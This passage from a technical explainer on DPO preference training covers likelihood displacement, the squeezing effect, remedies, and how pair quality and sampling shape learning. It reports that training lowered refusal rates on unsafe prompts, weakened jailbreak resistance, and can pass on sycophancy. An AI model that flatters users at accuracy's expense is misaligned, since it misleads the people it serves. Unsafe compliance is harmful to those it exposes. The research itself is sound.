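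Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred answer, they ran DPO on the single pair and recorded how far the preferred answer's probability fell, averaged over ten prompts:

- OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", went from 0.85 to 0.01 on "No", and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.
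- Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", went from 0.99 to 0.03 on "Yes", but variants such as "yes" in lower case took over, which is benign.

Earlier work attributed the effect to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since the effect appeared with a single example and in base models without SFT.

The cause lies in the last step of the network. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector, the *hidden embedding*, and scores each token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how negative the token is, with 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". The difference is 1 − 2 = −1, so a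 step of size 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. A model that began at 85% "No", 5% "Never" and 10% "Yes" ends at 53%, 1% and 46%. Training has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it has also shifted probability from both to "Yes".

Real vectors have thousands of coordinates and real responses have many tokens. For these, Razin and colleagues define the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. With H_w for the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen response, and H_l for the same sum over the rejected one:

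CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. The formula is the earlier condition on g_w and g_l with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls, so two responses can be worded quite differently and still have a high score.

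### A model trained to refuse

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can produce the opposite of what the training is meant to teach. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, write two responses to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the winner. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

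In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Such a pair contains no information about whether to refuse, but training on it still pushes down the probability of one refusal, and this made refusals in general less likely. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also made refusals less likely. Choosing the preferred response at random in both kinds of pair gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences did not cause the drop.

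Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They adjusted for length because the plain score tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Most of the discarded pairs contained two responses of the same kind, so a developer could get much of the benefit by not building such pairs.

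The experiment was a severe test because it used a narrow dataset and a model that already behaved mostly as intended. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in that setting.

Later studies have confirmed the effect and expanded the explanation for it. Kim and colleagues found that after one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, as did a response similar to it in meaning. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities between responses in different pairs, which a score computed pair by pair does not capture. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for direct methods and linked it to pairs that the model represents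 as similar.

### How pushing down one response can favour the likeliest

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a *squeezing effect*, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely output moves probability to the output that was already most likely.

The effect follows from the softmax, the function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers a token with probability p reduces its score by 1 − p and raises every other token's score by that token's own probability. Likely tokens therefore gain the most. The table shows one such step for a made-up vocabulary of four tokens:

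| Token | Before | Lower D only | Lower A only | Raise C and lower D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Although D started with a probability of only 1%, lowering it raises A's probability by ten percentage points, most of which come from B and C. Lowering A, which was likely to begin with, spreads probability over all the other responses. This is one reason why on-policy responses, which the model is already likely to produce, are safer to use as rejected examples.

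In the last column, C is the chosen token, and its probability rises. Raising C and lowering D have opposite side effects on A and B, which cancel exactly. In a full-length pair, however, the two responses soon diverge. After that, the upward and downward pushes apply to tokens with different preceding text, so their side effects no longer cancel exactly.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on fixed pairs from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). Concentrating probability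 on the top tokens reinforces the model's existing tendencies, which might explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) narrow this claim in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They accept that the squeezing account describes a single downward update, but object to extending it to a whole run of DPO, in which the push up on chosen responses and the push down on rejected ones interact. They measured, at successive points in training, whether each push moved the model towards the answers it would eventually give. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, the push up accounted for most of this movement and the push down had no clear effect on it. On prompts from another dataset, the push down became the main influence later in training. Removing the push down early in training lowered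 win rates, which suggests that it also usefully restrains the push up. These findings do not contradict the measured falls in probability, because Wang and colleagues tracked the direction of training rather than the probability of the chosen responses.

Two other studies examine what makes squeezing worse. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks low. The DPO weight shrinks for these pairs, but often not enough to eliminate the downward push. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* finds that downward updates grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids them.

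### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy adds an imitation term to the loss, so that lowering the chosen response's probability is no longer free:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(y_w | x)

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found this term crucial when they trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on correct and incorrect chains of reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, although that gain belongs to the whole procedure, which ran for several rounds. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) gives the log-probabilities at the same point in training with and without the term:

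| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With imitation term | −126 | −222 | 96 |
| Without | −166 | −350 | 184 |

The term kept the chosen responses more likely but roughly halved the gap that DPO is designed to widen. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the collapse but improved refusal rates less than filtering did.

Making the chosen responses more probable does not always make a model better. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods. The models with the best win rates usually assigned middling probabilities to the chosen responses. Models that assigned them very high probabilities recalled facts better but wrote less varied text.

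A more targeted remedy penalises the chosen response only when it falls below its reference probability. DPO-Positive, the method introduced in *Smaug* (2024), subtracts a penalty inside the loss. With *a* and *b* for the chosen and rejected log-ratios:

DPO-Positive loss = −log σ(β × (a − b − λ × max(0, −a)))

With λ at 1 and β at 0.1, a pair with log-ratios of +1 and −3 still has a loss of 0.51, but a pair with −2 and −6 now has a loss of 0.60. *Smaug* reports better results than DPO across many datasets, including ones whose paired responses differ widely. The developer has to set λ, and the penalty also discourages harmless falls in the preferred response's probability.

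Pipano and colleagues change the divergence instead. The standard penalty, applied only to responses in the data, is smallest when their probabilities have fallen to 1/e of the reference value. The replacement, SquaredPO, is smallest when the probabilities have not changed. In effect, it divides β by the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability, so the margin grows much faster as a response becomes less likely. If the chosen response keeps its reference probability and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3, the margin at β = 0.1 is about 6, against 0.3 under DPO. The weight on the pair is then almost zero, so the rejected response's probability falls little further. Pipano and colleagues found less displacement on a summarising task, and performance that was competitive with DPO's but not clearly better.

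Changing the data instead of the loss can also reduce displacement. CHES filtering did better than the imitation term on refusals, but it discarded at least 85% of the pairs. The scores also depend on the model, so each new model requires scoring the data again. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues that ambiguous pairs may still hold useful information, even if a margin-based loss handles them badly. Razin and colleagues also tried replacing the model's own pairs with responses from a range of other models. This avoided displacement altogether but required people to label the responses.

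Ren and Sutherland suggest running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO starts. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing. The extra training made the model slightly worse at first, with a win rate of 47% against a model trained the usual way. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The method makes sense if the rejected responses are decent answers that happened to lose, but it would be a poor idea if they are dangerous, since the model would first learn to produce them.

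### When a falling chosen probability is harmless

A chosen response is only the better of two, and both may be poor. Under the optimal policy derived in the previous section, a response's log-ratio is r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), so any response with a reward below β × log Z(x) should become less likely, even if it won its comparison. Lowering the probability of such a chosen response therefore serves the objective, provided that the probability goes to better answers.

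Some decline is also to be expected when the reference model has learned to imitate the chosen responses, which is common practice. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that, averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio equals minus a divergence:

average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A divergence is positive whenever two distributions differ, so this average must fall below zero as soon as the policy changes. In the earlier made-up example with three responses, even the optimal policy at β = 1 has an average of about −0.27. If SFT has made the reference model's responses match the chosen ones, the chosen responses' average log-ratio must fall too. In a summarising experiment without prior SFT, the chosen responses' log-ratios stayed above zero. *From r to Q* still warns that lowering the probability of all the training data in favour of unseen responses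 could lead to overfitting.

The size of the fall also matters. Shi and colleagues found that a slight decrease made outputs more varied and improved win rates, up to a point. They suggest watching the model's ten most likely next tokens for signs that it has passed that point. Under DPO, the entropy of these ten (how evenly probability is spread among them) rose and later began to fall, often at about the same time as win rates. With another loss, the warning sign was a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes outputs more random and can cause a model to mix languages. The DPO loss shows neither sign and can keep improving throughout.

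## The paired responses: their quality and their differences

A model can learn only from the differences between the two responses in a preference pair. In DPO, this is because the loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, each a sum over tokens. If both responses open with the same sentence, that sentence adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a version of this for a whole dataset. Write π_w(y | x) for the frequency of a response among the chosen responses to a prompt, and π_l(y | x) for its frequency among the rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is:

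π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

A response that is equally common among the chosen and rejected responses keeps its reference weight. If a response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, training doubles its weight at β = 1 and multiplies it by about 1,000 at β = 0.1. This holds whether or not the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Training can also change something that both responses share, but only as a side effect. In the previous section, for example, training on pairs in which both responses were refusals made refusals rarer.

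Researchers disagree about how good the chosen responses need to be. One group found that a model can improve after training on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, while another found that the quality of the chosen response matters more than anything else about the pair.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model even if imitating the better response would make it worse. Their simplest test used a quality that a program can count, the number of bold headings in an answer. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts:

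| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, because it already wrote about six. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81, and the model ended up putting nearly every word in bold. The two controls rule out a general effect of DPO, because reversing the pairs lowered the number and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

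The result scored very well on the measure chosen for the test, but no reader would want it. In every pair, the response with more headings was marked as better, and no pair included a response with too many. The formula above cannot predict the figure of 81, because no response in the data had that many headings. The network extended the difference between the paired responses far beyond the examples. Imitation also overshot when the examples had nine headings, but by much less.

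A second experiment used ordinary answers. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, which left nothing from a model as strong as the Llama 3 models they meant to train. The best remaining source was Vicuna-33B, an older open model. They then compared DPO on the remaining pairs with SFT on the chosen responses alone, using the average of eight benchmarks:

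| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

In a third experiment, the chosen responses were the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers to 50,000 prompts, and the rejected ones came from the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, so no chosen response could be better than what the larger model already wrote. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gains from DPO in these two experiments are small, so the evidence comes mostly from the contrast with SFT and with the reversed pairs.

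### Matching a recipe with stronger teachers

The gains were larger in a realistic post-training run. The Tülu 3 recipe collects answers from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept its prompts and its SFT model, which has 8 billion parameters, and replaced everything else. One small model wrote all the chosen responses and the next smaller model in the same family wrote all the rejected ones. No judge checked which was better. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks:

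| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. It scored 0.4 points higher than the original, but this is best read as a tie because Geng and colleagues kept the best of five random seeds for that run, as Tülu 3 did. Data from the same pair of teachers also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2, scoring 55.0 against 54.8. Model size was a good substitute for a judge, since GPT-4o's choices agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling the data with those choices gave a slightly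 lower average of 62.9.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is about as weak as the student on average but much stronger in mathematics. It scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark to the student's 31.2, so some of the student's improvement in mathematics may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The Llama pairs are clearer evidence that a student can improve by learning from a teacher no better than itself. The Llama teacher scored 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the student's 76.0, and training on its pairs raised the student to 81.5.

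Geng and colleagues read through the Qwen pairs and found no single respect in which the larger model was always better. In one pair, the question is how many cupcakes remain after everyone present in a class has taken one. The larger model correctly answers 4, while the smaller one answers 6 because it does not count the teacher and the teacher's aide. In other pairs the larger model adds detail, or explains an answer that the smaller model states in one word.

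A pair of models can also differ in ways the developer does not want. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to *jailbreak*, or trick into answering unsafe requests, than the 1.5-billion one. After training on their pairs, the student's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student picked up this difference along with the useful ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the score also fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 pairs and to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, even though the larger Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the smaller one. All three datasets use the same prompts, which may be part of the cause. Pairs built from a larger and a smaller model can also pass on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes the answer less accurate. The section on AI judges discusses this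 problem.

Ettinger and colleagues adopted the method for the OLMo 3 reasoning model, taking chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. They report that further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's score on every task tested, probably because the model had already seen better examples in earlier training. But DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

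### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each model is a list of *d* weights, or an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, and it answers yes or no to each input. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° from the correct arrow, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° from it.

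Both teachers label the same inputs, and training pushes the student towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's, with both arrows scaled to length 1. The component of this difference in the correct direction is cos 54° − cos 72°, or about 0.28. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are poor.

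The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Writing α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the three angles (student, better teacher and worse teacher), training can improve the student if:

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how closely the errors in the difference align with the student's own errors. In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. For the student and teachers above, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help if there are more than 2,000 weights.

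The improvement also depends on stopping training in time. If training continued indefinitely, the student's arrow would come to match the difference itself, including its errors, and in this example it would be right only about 57% of the time.

The proof explains how a gain is possible, but real language models may meet its conditions less often. It assumes the teachers' errors are random, whereas language models learn from much the same text, so the teachers may well share the student's mistakes.

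### The chosen response or the gap

Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the same starting model, the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3. For each prompt they collected five responses and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied one side of the pair at a time. These are the results on UltraFeedback prompts, with scores on AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length:

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
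|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Changing the rejected response moved the AlpacaEval score by about 3 points, and changing the chosen response moved it by about 11. But a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses if the rejected one stays the same, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap.

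A further experiment more directly separated the effect of the chosen responses' quality from that of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 33.0. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the AlpacaEval score by only 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the score by 0.8.

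Pan and colleagues also find that DPO almost reduces to imitation when the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. Pushing down responses in proportion to how often the policy writes them has no net effect on average, because the probabilities must sum to 1. At small β, this leaves only the push up on the chosen responses and a weak penalty for leaving the reference model. In practice, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, while SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8.

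That last figure does much to reconcile the two studies. SFT on the best responses nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score in Pan and colleagues' experiment, so those responses were clearly better than the model's own, at least by that benchmark. Geng and colleagues deliberately removed any such advantage, and SFT on their weak responses made the model worse. A model can learn both from good examples and from informative differences between paired responses, and each study mainly varied one of these.

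Geng and colleagues' own results also suggest that the quality of the chosen response matters. They built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average score gap within pairs until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than their gap would predict. That model was the only source of chosen responses much weaker than the student. Improving the chosen responses seems to help a good deal until they reach roughly the student's own level, and to add little beyond it.

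Widening the gaps in Pan and colleagues' data may have done so little because most of the gaps were already past the point where the benefit levels off. Their results also partly support delta learning, since even training on pairs of low and worst responses doubled the AlpacaEval score. The quality of the chosen responses had a large effect mostly on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, the models trained on the seven datasets all scored within 2.2 points of one another.

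Studies still disagree about whether raising the quality of chosen responses above the threshold helps. Pan and colleagues gained 5.6 points on AlpacaEval by going from high-quality chosen responses to the best ones, whereas Geng and colleagues found that stronger teachers did little to improve their 11-benchmark average. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt, while Geng and colleagues used average scores for whole models, so their quality scales cannot be compared directly. A developer on a small budget could reasonably aim for chosen responses about as good as the model's own and rejected responses that are clearly worse. For open-ended chat, better chosen responses may be worth paying for.

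When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and the 14- or 32-billion one wrote the rejected ones, training made the student worse. Neither account predicts this, because the chosen responses were excellent and the gap was positive, though small. During training, the student became less likely to produce either response. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than anything the student writes, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

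### Responses from the model itself or from elsewhere

*Coverage* describes how well the responses in a dataset represent those that an ideal policy would write. Kim and colleagues work out how one step of DPO changes the probability of a single response, assuming for simplicity that each response's probability can change independently. The probability rises if the response wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit reward predicts, and falls if it wins fewer. A response that wins 70% of the time when the policy predicts 80% therefore becomes less likely. The change is also proportional to how often the response appears in the data, so the step does not directly change the probability of an excellent response that never appears. In a real network, that probability may still rise if the response resembles one that does appear.

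On-policy responses improve coverage as training goes on. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains the process for a simplified class of policies whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The first batch of comparisons moves the policy somewhat closer to the best one. Its next responses then resemble the best policy's responses more closely, so comparing them is more informative. To bring the error down to ε, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to:

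- C / ε² in the worst case, if all responses come from the starting model
- C × log(1/ε), if each batch comes from the latest policy

C is larger when the starting model's coverage is worse. For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying C are 10,000 and about 4.6. On-policy training doesn't remove C, because each batch must still be large enough to contain some useful responses. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the best policy. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online preference optimisation in practice mostly reshapes what a model already does, because it can use only the responses that the model produces.

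A weak model might therefore do better to start with other models' responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested this on three models, using UltraFeedback prompts and the same AI judge for all the labels. The off-policy responses were the ones already in UltraFeedback. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO:

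| Model | Before | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters, after SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

On-policy pairs helped Llama-3 about three times as much as off-policy pairs did, but they helped Zephyr less than half as much and made Phi-2 worse. After a first round of training on off-policy pairs, however, Zephyr gained more from on-policy ones. A second off-policy round raised its score from 20.8 to 23.8, while an on-policy round raised it to 33.3.

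Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses, to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs high-quality ones, which by then it can write itself. On its own, this conclusion partly restates the results, because a model's stage is inferred from which kind of data helped it. They also propose telling the stages apart by estimating whether the model's own responses or the off-policy ones are closer to the text the judge prefers.

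Replacing only part of the data can also help. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the chosen responses were poor, it rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

### Which samples to pair

A developer who draws many on-policy responses for each prompt must choose which two to keep. The usual method scores them with a reward model and pairs the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that this method stops working as the number of samples grows. Across four models based on Llama-3 and Mistral, going from 5 samples per prompt to 200 brought no steady improvement, and it made results clearly worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

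One reason may be that the rewards of the best and worst responses move further apart as more responses are sampled. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 5 samples are on average about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, and the best and worst of 200 are about 2.7 away. To find out which pairings work best, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses to each prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean (μ) and to one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side of it. They trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

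The strongest pairing in most cases was μ + 2σ over μ − 2σ. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than best over worst. Pairs with a small gap performed poorly. Choosing μ + 2σ over μ + σ gave only 34.6%, and in a similar pairing the training loss hardly fell, which suggests the model could not distinguish the two responses. Of the six pairings examined, best over worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

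For practical use, they recommend taking the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of 5 random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although under a normal distribution it is usually much less extreme. With this rule, performance mostly rose up to 200 samples. At 400 samples, it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, against 42.0% for best over worst. However, an earlier study had reported 48.2% for best over worst with only 5 samples, so the extra sampling takes a lot of computation for a small gain.

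These results fit both sides of the earlier dispute. Performance rose with the quality of the chosen response, as Pan and colleagues would expect, but only when the gap between the two responses was wide enough. None of the 21 pairings left a model worse than it had started, unlike the pairs from the largest Qwen models. That may be because every response here came from the model being trained, so training never lowered the probability of responses far better than the model's own.

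### Differences that sampling rarely produces

A reward model can only rank the responses it is given, and repeated sampling may never produce some kinds of response. For example, if a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but every sampled answer may be secular. That preference is then not measurable in the sense defined in the first section.

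Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how common this problem is by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. Three of the answers were hand-picked to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

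The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Most people's average choices were near the middle of both scales, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

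Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had an AI judge place the answers on the same scales. In English, all the models' answers were almost exclusively secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human scores fell within the models' range. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The human scores exclude cases where people picked the default Llama answer, so the figure does not mean that the other 59% would reject a typical model's answer.

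Developers often try to get more variety by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. This did not reliably widen the range of values, because a model can word the same view in many ways. Asking for variety directly worked much better. Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The table shows how often a set of four answers contained at least one of the given kind, averaged over the models:

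| Value | Four separate samples | Four answers written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

To see whether this affects what a model can learn, they used prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people. They prepared three sets of responses: separate samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 different models, and answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written together. An AI judge then labelled each set as if it always preferred one of the four values. Zhang and colleagues applied four methods to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

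- showing the model ten examples in its prompt
- SFT on the chosen responses
- DPO
- GRPO

None of the methods could steer the models effectively with either set of separate samples. After SFT, DPO or GRPO, the trained model beat the original in about half of comparisons, no better than chance. When the answers were written together, models trained with these three methods won about 70% to 90% of comparisons, and showing examples in the prompt also worked better. Results improved for all four values, including the secular and self-expressive ones that the models already favoured. So responses from one model with the right instruction were more useful than responses from 21 models without it.

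The same judge labelled the data and scored the results. On a hand-labelled test, it was right 86% of the time on the first scale and 78% on the second. Its errors are unlikely to explain the difference between the sets of responses, because the same judge scored them all. The experiment does not show how well the method works with people's labels, which are less consistent than those from a judge that always prefers one value.

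Zhang and colleagues used this kind of sampling to build Community Alignment, the dataset that supplied the example of outfit ideas in the first section. At the first turn of each conversation, a model wrote three answers together and a default Llama response made up the fourth. Movva and colleagues, who extracted the typical differences between paired responses automatically, compared the result with PRISM. Both projects had asked people to start conversations about values, but the pairs they produced measure different preferences:

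| Dataset | How the responses were written | Typical differences within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Separately, by 21 models at high temperature | Whether the response engages with a question about abortion or declines, gives an opinion or stays neutral, and keeps a formal tone |
| Community Alignment | Together, by one model asked for diverse values | Whether the response stresses sustainability, suggests practical steps or a change of mindset, and is optimistic or critical |

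A model trained on PRISM can learn when to give an opinion and in what tone, but less about which substantive answer people want. Community Alignment has the opposite strengths because its responses are fairly uniform in style. Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to the sampling methods, which is plausible, but the datasets also differ in language. In Community Alignment, 66% of comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. The paired responses in many standard datasets differ only slightly in values, which limits how far training on them can change a model's stances.

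Asking for diverse values has drawbacks too. The answers are less typical of what the model would write unprompted, so they are further from on-policy. Some may also bring in a value that has little to do with the request, as the thrift-shop answer in the first section probably did.

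## The choice of prompts and how far training carries beyond them

Each preference label compares two responses to the same prompt, and the DPO loss on that pair contains only the probabilities of those two responses. If a model could store its behaviour on each prompt separately, training on one prompt would therefore not affect the others. But real networks use the same parameters for every prompt, so a few hundred thousand pairs can change a model's answers to requests that appear nowhere in the dataset.

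The DPO gradient gives the size of this carry-over. After a small step on a pair with prompt *x*, the log-probability of a response y′ to another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to:

∇ log π(y′ | x′) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Training a model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one also makes y′, a response to another prompt, more likely if both require much the same parameter changes. If the changes have nothing in common, the probability of y′ barely changes. A developer picks the training prompts, but how training affects other prompts depends on how the network represents them.

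Preference training with a separate reward model uses two sets of prompts. The first is used to collect labelled comparisons, and the second, which needs no labels, is used to train the policy. Ivison and colleagues note that most developers reuse the first set for the second step or take prompts from a general pool of user requests. Developers could also choose prompts for a particular task without labelling more data, provided that the reward model gives sensible scores on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

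### Where prompts come from

| Source | Examples | Tends to over-represent | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer requests | InstructGPT | What early customers did with the product, mostly in English | Other languages, academic tasks |
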